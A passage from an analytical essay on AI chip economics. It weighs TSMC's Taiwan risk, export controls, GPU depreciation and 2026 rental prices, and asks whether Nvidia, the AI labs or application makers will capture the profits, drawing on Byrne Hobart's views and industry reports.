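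Political pressure is more likely to change where TSMC builds and whom it serves than to stop production. China could threaten companies that deal with Taiwan, and the United States could demand more factories in America. Companies already avoid taking a position on Taiwan's status. Hobart observed in 2020 that Marriott listed TSMC's home city, Hsinchu, under "Mainland China and Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan", while airline bookings named no country. New factories take years to build, so this pressure would work slowly and give customers time to adapt.

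Export restrictions stop sales to particular buyers, and governments can reverse them quickly. China barred its major technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips in September 2025, and by January 2026 the United States was moving to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip. During a shortage, TSMC loses little from such restrictions because other customers want the same capacity, but Chinese buyers lose more. China's leading foundry, SMIC, has a process comparable to TSMC's 5-nanometer generation, but the process costs 40–50% more and reportedly has about a third of the yield (the share of chips that work), according to Asia Society's *America’s technology siege is working*.

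### Whether chips deter a war

In 2020 Hobart thought that economic ties deterred China from going to war over Taiwan. China relied on consumer electronics and the electronics industry relied on TSMC, which made conflict "murderously expensive, at least for now". He also thought that local officials in China had reasons to oppose a war, because trade with Taiwan and Taiwanese-owned factories helped them meet their economic targets. He likened this to the theory that countries with McDonald's restaurants don't fight each other. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is evidence against that theory, since both countries had McDonald's at the time. A government that badly wants territory may accept enormous economic losses.

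Thompson argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it a decisive military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC. He would therefore sell Nvidia's chips to China and let Huawei buy from TSMC, but ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories so that China stays dependent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Asia Society also opposes the sales, because it thinks the controls are slowing China's AI companies as intended. The disagreement is hard to settle because the same chips that give China a stake in Taiwan's safety also strengthen its AI.

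Hobart himself identified the main weakness of deterrence. He wrote that the "really scary numbers" were sales of chipmaking equipment rather than troop counts, because they showed Chinese manufacturers investing substantially more than Taiwanese ones. He added, with Intel as his example, that spending money on factories is very different from making competitive chips. SMIC's high costs and low yields support this caveat.

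China can become less afraid of losing TSMC without matching it. *High stakes in the U.S.-China AI chip race* interprets the 2025 ban on Nvidia purchases as a sign that China was becoming less vulnerable to disruption in Taiwan while the United States remained exposed. If export controls already keep TSMC's best AI chips out of China, destroying the factories would hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones. Deterrence therefore looks weaker for AI chips than for the consumer electronics Hobart had in mind. New factories in Arizona would make a war less damaging to the United States but also give it less reason to prevent one.

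### Why investors can't diversify the risk away

A small yearly chance of disaster can greatly reduce a company's value. A constant yearly profit discounted at 8% is worth 12.5 times that profit (1 ÷ 0.08). A 2% yearly chance of losing the profit for good acts much like adding two points to the discount rate, so the value falls to about 10 times the profit (1 ÷ 0.10). If the profit were growing by 4% a year, the value would fall by a larger share, from 25 times to about 16, because more of the value comes from profits in the distant future. This calculation is not Hobart's, and the 2% is not an estimate of the chance of war. But Hobart told Patel that geopolitical changes can be permanent, and gave the example of copper mining, which peaked under the Roman Empire and took about a thousand years to recover.

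Investors usually limit risk by owning companies that are unlikely to get into trouble at the same time. Owning Nvidia, cloud companies and AI labs together protects investors well against competition between them. If Google's TPU takes sales from Nvidia, an investor who owns both companies has a gain on Google to set against the loss on Nvidia. The same portfolio does not protect against a war over Taiwan, which would leave Nvidia with few chips to sell, cloud companies with few to install and labs with little new computing to rent. Custom accelerators would not solve the problem, since their designers mostly use TSMC too. Cloud companies might do better at first, because rents would rise on the GPUs they already owned, but they would struggle to replace those GPUs as they aged.

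Hobart had no good hedge against an invasion of Taiwan. He advised treating an invasion and the success of AI as separate bets, and said that in a bad enough disaster an investor's portfolio would hardly matter. He thought the nearest thing to a hedge was South Korea's chip factories, because Korea was most likely to catch up if Taiwan were no longer an option, but he warned that they didn't make the same chips. SK Hynix and Samsung also depend on TSMC's output, because much of the high-bandwidth memory they sell goes into AI chips that TSMC makes.

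## Whether chip profits will outlast those of models and applications

Nvidia earns far more from AI than the labs that use its chips, but Hobart is unsure where the profits will end up. In Capital Gains, he considers what happens if models keep improving with more computing power, if progress slows, and if one lab wins. He does not work through the case where models become interchangeable, although his telecom comparison is relevant to it. In an issue of The Diff that recommends Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Huang, Hobart disclosed that he has an investment that gains if Nvidia's shares rise.

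### If more computing keeps making models better

Hobart thinks Nvidia would probably prefer that labs get steady improvements only by increasing their computing power faster and faster. Nvidia would then take a larger share of the world's capital expenditure every year.

That result depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. Suppose each equal step of improvement takes three times as much computing as the last, while the price of computing halves between steps. Each step then costs 1.5 times as much as the one before, and after five more steps the cost is more than seven times as high. If the price instead fell by more than two thirds between steps, spending would shrink even though the models kept improving.

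Hobart claims that a lab must match its rivals' growth or become irrelevant. Labs therefore can't wait for cheaper chips, which gives chipmakers more pricing power. His claim also implies, though he doesn't say so, that labs could build much better models and still pay most of the proceeds to their suppliers.

Companies that own GPUs face a different risk, because rapid progress can make their chips obsolete. In a November 2025 interview, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Byrne Hobart: AI bubble is pro-social*, Hobart said CoreWeave can succeed only in a narrow range of outcomes, where AI is useful enough to keep its GPUs busy but the next generation of chips isn't so good that the old ones become worthless.

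### If progress slows

Hobart thinks slower progress would hurt Nvidia's sales but could lengthen the life of existing GPUs. Besides the shift toward inference, he expects AI companies to get better at routing simple requests to weaker models on older hardware.

Longer GPU lives would help the chips' owners and the banks that lend to them, but would hurt Nvidia again by reducing demand for replacements. A fleet of six million GPUs needs two million replacements a year if each chip lasts three years, but only one million if each lasts six. (This arithmetic is not Hobart's.) Nvidia's customers could put off buying, which would give them more power over prices, and application makers would benefit from cheaper computing.

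Estimates of a GPU's useful life depend on which costs its revenue must cover. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate of about three years, after which a chip's revenue no longer covers depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital. But an owner who has already paid for the chip may as well keep running it while it brings in more than it costs to operate. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* therefore puts the end later, when electricity and cooling cost more than the market will pay for the chip's output. For an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, those costs are roughly 25 cents an hour, so it can be a poor investment and still run for years. This figure assumes electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and an eight-chip server that draws about 10 kilowatts, plus cooling.

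### What older GPUs rent for

The price of renting an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Some customers renewed at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall sharply once Nvidia shipped large numbers of its newer Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply. Princeton CITP also thought rental prices did not support long chip lives.

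Rents rose further during the year. The September prices below come from the computing marketplace Ornn, as reported by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The November prices come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| GPU, oldest first | September 7, 2026 ($ per hour) | November 28, 2026 ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.28 | 2.95 |
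| H200 | 4.56 | 6.88 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 6.75 | 9.52 |

The two columns may measure slightly different things. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price of $3.53, and the difference between those two prices was larger than the H100's apparent fall. But an H100 rented for about half as much as a B200 in September and less than a third as much in November. Tunguz (2026) reads a widening gap between generations as a sign of depreciation, because new models make newer designs more valuable. High dollar rents help owners repay their loans now, but the gap between generations is a better guide to what an old chip will earn once new ones are easy to get.

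The cost of running models on older chips offers some support for Hobart's point about routing. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) calculated the cost of running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on rented GPUs. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, uses only a small part of its network for each token. Running it cost $0.12 per million tokens on a fully used A100, a chip from 2020, compared with $0.27 on an H100 and $0.15 on a B200. The B200 was much cheaper for a model that uses its whole network for every token. The A100 and H100 figures for gpt-oss-120b come from different test setups, so the size of the A100's lead is uncertain.

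Customers want A100s. Occupancy rose from 74% to 90% between March and September 2026, while the rental price rose 20%. Ornn does not establish that open-weight models caused these increases.

SemiAnalysis found that some training jobs got the best value from the older H100s, while large inference jobs ran best on the newest racks. This does not fully fit Hobart's account, in which old chips move from training to inference.

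The 2026 GPU rents also can't confirm his argument about slower progress, because progress did not slow. Old GPUs stayed valuable because new ones were scarce. Expensive memory pushed up server prices, which led some operators to delay new clusters and made the shortage worse. If progress had slowed, demand for inference might also have grown more slowly, and the same chips might have rented for less.

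Ornn's longer-term prices imply that the newer chips will lose much of their value. For the fourth and fifth years of a contract, the implied price is 74% of the current one-month price for an A100, 47% for an H100 and 31% for a B200. These are analysts' estimates, not prices at which anyone can trade. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* also doubts that anyone can be very confident about prices three to five years ahead.

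### If one lab wins

A lab strong enough to dictate terms to Nvidia would probably also have power over application makers, who would have nowhere else to buy the best model. Hobart wrote only about the danger to Nvidia. TSMC would be safer than Nvidia because a lab that designs its own chips still needs a foundry to make them.

Labs are already looking for alternatives to Nvidia, though none has won yet. OpenAI has a 10-gigawatt custom-chip program with Broadcom and a 6-gigawatt deal with AMD, according to UncoverAlpha. In early December 2026, it was in talks to put its own chip, Jalapeño, in an SB Energy data center, according to a headline in The Information. Nvidia could therefore lose some of its bargaining power even if no lab ever dominates.

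### If models become interchangeable

When customers can swap one model for another, labs have to compete on price. *unit economics vs the singularity* argues that AI labs lack the high switching costs that protect software companies. Competitors can also train a cheap model on the output of a better one, a method called distillation. If the cheap model is nearly as good, prices fall toward the cost of the computing needed to run it.

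Chipmakers could benefit at first from a price war among AI labs. Alderson, in *Winners and losers in the coming AI margin collapse (part 2)*, expects them and memory makers to be the winners, because cheaper models attract more use and hardware is scarce. According to a16z's *Charts of the Week*, the average price of paid tokens fell from about 90 cents to 50 cents per million over part of a year, while usage nearly doubled. Total spending on those tokens therefore rose by only about a tenth. The extra usage needs more computing, but customers are not paying much more for it, so labs can't keep buying chips to meet that demand unless the cost of serving each token falls as quickly as its price.

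Customers do not yet treat models as interchangeable. The investment firm Activant Capital compared models by cost and ability and found that a better combination of the two did not predict higher usage. Habit, trust or the work of switching may explain this, and each gives labs some pricing power.

According to TBPN Digest, Hobart doubts that the world needs 50 nearly equal general-purpose models. He expects the market for general-purpose models to consolidate while narrow models multiply, such as one that writes only in the programming language Rust. An orchestration layer would pass each request to the right model. Whoever runs that layer might have the most pricing power, since they would decide which models get used.

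### When everyone builds too much

The telecom bust shows how any of these advantages can disappear. Once a network is built, carrying more data costs almost nothing. Owners with spare capacity would rather sell it cheaply than leave it idle, so competition pushes the price toward zero, and the money investors lose goes to users through lower prices.

GPUs are not quite like that, because they use a lot of electricity. But if an H100 rents for $2.95 an hour and uses 25 cents of electricity and cooling, the rental price could fall by about 90% before its owner would switch it off. Long before that, renting an old GPU would be cheaper than buying a new one, and Nvidia's orders would drop. Nvidia would keep the money from chips it had already sold, while the chips' owners and lenders took the losses.

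Competition between labs makes overbuilding more likely, because each lab may be right to match its rivals even though together they could build more than users will pay for.

*Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation*, which Hobart wrote with Tobias Huber, gives a more favorable account of such races. It describes "inflection bubbles", in which investors bet that the future will be very different from the past, and one group's spending makes related projects less risky for others. A passage quoted in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* gives the example of internet providers and search engines, which made online shops a better idea. Hobart applied this to chips in the 2025 interview, arguing that if TSMC doesn't believe in AI, it builds too few factories, Nvidia can't ship enough chips and models stop improving. In his view, the industry meets future demand by building more than current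 demand requires. Investors can take little reassurance from this argument, because it is about the benefit to society.

Ben Thompson objects in *The Benefits of Bubbles* that chips wear out or become obsolete within about five years, whereas the telecom companies' fiber was useful long after they went bankrupt. Hobart answered that power plants could be the lasting asset this time. After a crash, electricity might be plentiful and cheap, which would lower the cost of inference and keep old GPUs running for longer. The effect on a new data center would be small, since by Bernstein's figures electricity costs about a fifth as much as yearly depreciation. It would matter more for old chips, because electricity is one of the few costs their owner can still avoid.

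Thompson called AI a bubble in late 2025 but had changed his mind by March 2026. He joked in Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) that his change of mind might be the best evidence of a bubble.

There were signs of excess capacity by the end of the year. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply". Days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers had seen AI startups quietly trying to rent out capacity. EconoTimes' rental prices were less worrying. In the week to November 28, they rose for the H100, H200 and B200 and fell only for the B300, the newest chip it tracked. A few weeks of mixed prices are too little evidence to tell whether the shortage is ending.

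### Who earned the money in late 2026

The latest results favor the chip layer by a wide margin. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) give the labs' third-quarter figures. Nvidia's quarter ended on October 25.

| Company | Revenue ($ billion) | Change from a year earlier | Result ($ billion) |
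|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 115.8 | doubled | 65.3 profit |
| Anthropic | 17 | grew twelvefold | 0.6 operating loss |
| OpenAI | 10 | nearly tripled | 10.9 adjusted operating loss |

Nvidia's data center sales were four times the two labs' combined revenue. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter but a loss in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. That is fairly direct evidence of suppliers' pricing power and counts against Nishball and colleagues' claim that labs had begun to capture most of the value.

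Operating losses also include the cost of developing future models, so they don't show whether today's models make money. The evidence for OpenAI's models is mixed. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites press reports that the company's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to about 33% in 2025. But Les Barclays's *Who Captures the Value If AI Inference Becomes Cheap?* cites a Bloomberg report that its compute margin rose from 35% in January 2024 to 70% in October 2025. Compute margin deducts only the cost of running models for paying users, so it can rise while free users lower the gross margin. By comparison, Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%.

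The companies that rent out chips earn much less than Nvidia. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* (2026) cites an estimate by the analyst Azeem Azhar that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation. That left $4 billion for electricity, staff and interest.

The evidence on application makers is mostly about growth. Derek Thompson (2026) reports that the payments company Stripe has found AI companies are increasing revenue faster than any earlier generation of companies it has seen. Fast growth doesn't guarantee profit, because an application maker may pay much of its revenue to a lab. The investor Apoorv Agrawal told The Stanford Review that value would move from semiconductors to applications. *Up the Stack* argues that labs will probably find durable profits in applications by building AI into customers' operations,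 which makes switching expensive. If it is right, many of today's application makers will compete with the labs that supply them.

A shortage can show who controls the scarce input and how much buyers will pay for it, but not how much of Nvidia's margin comes from scarcity and how much from its software and systems, because both raise prices in the same way. Nvidia doubled its sales in a year without losing margin, which is encouraging, but demand was also growing quickly. Its margin will be properly tested only when customers can get as many chips as they want.

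Chip orders would also be among the easiest things for customers to cut in a slump. UncoverAlpha notes that the big cloud companies and Meta have committed years ahead to land, buildings and power, but describe much of their future AI spending as optional.

### Profit can move between chip companies

The chip layer could stay profitable while Nvidia's share of the profit shrinks. Tunguz describes shortages moving from one server component to another, from GPUs in 2023 to memory in 2024 and 2025, ordinary processors in late 2025 and disk drives in 2026. Each shortage lets a different group of suppliers raise prices.

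Memory makers have made the most visible gains. The DRAM in Bernstein's one-gigawatt site costs $3.2 billion. Before the sixfold price rise that SemiAnalysis reported in May 2026, it would have cost a little over $0.5 billion. The increase of about $2.7 billion is more than a quarter of Nvidia's gross profit on the site's GPUs. Buyers seem to have paid most of the increase so far, since Nvidia's margin has held up, but Nvidia expects a lower margin next quarter, which may mean that it is starting to pay some too. Memory makers' gains may not last either. One company's DRAM is a close substitute for another's, so new factories should eventually bring prices down.

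TSMC has a stronger position than Nvidia. If a customer switches from Nvidia's GPUs to a custom accelerator, TSMC usually keeps the order. It also still has room to raise its prices.

Google is the most direct threat to Nvidia within the chip layer. It long kept its TPUs in its own data centers. According to The Primer Desk (2026), its parent, Alphabet, now records revenue from selling TPU systems and has agreed to supply them to customers' sites. Alphabet expects most of the revenue from those agreements in 2027. Nvidia will then have to compete with TPUs for customers that own their data centers as well as those that rent from Google's cloud.
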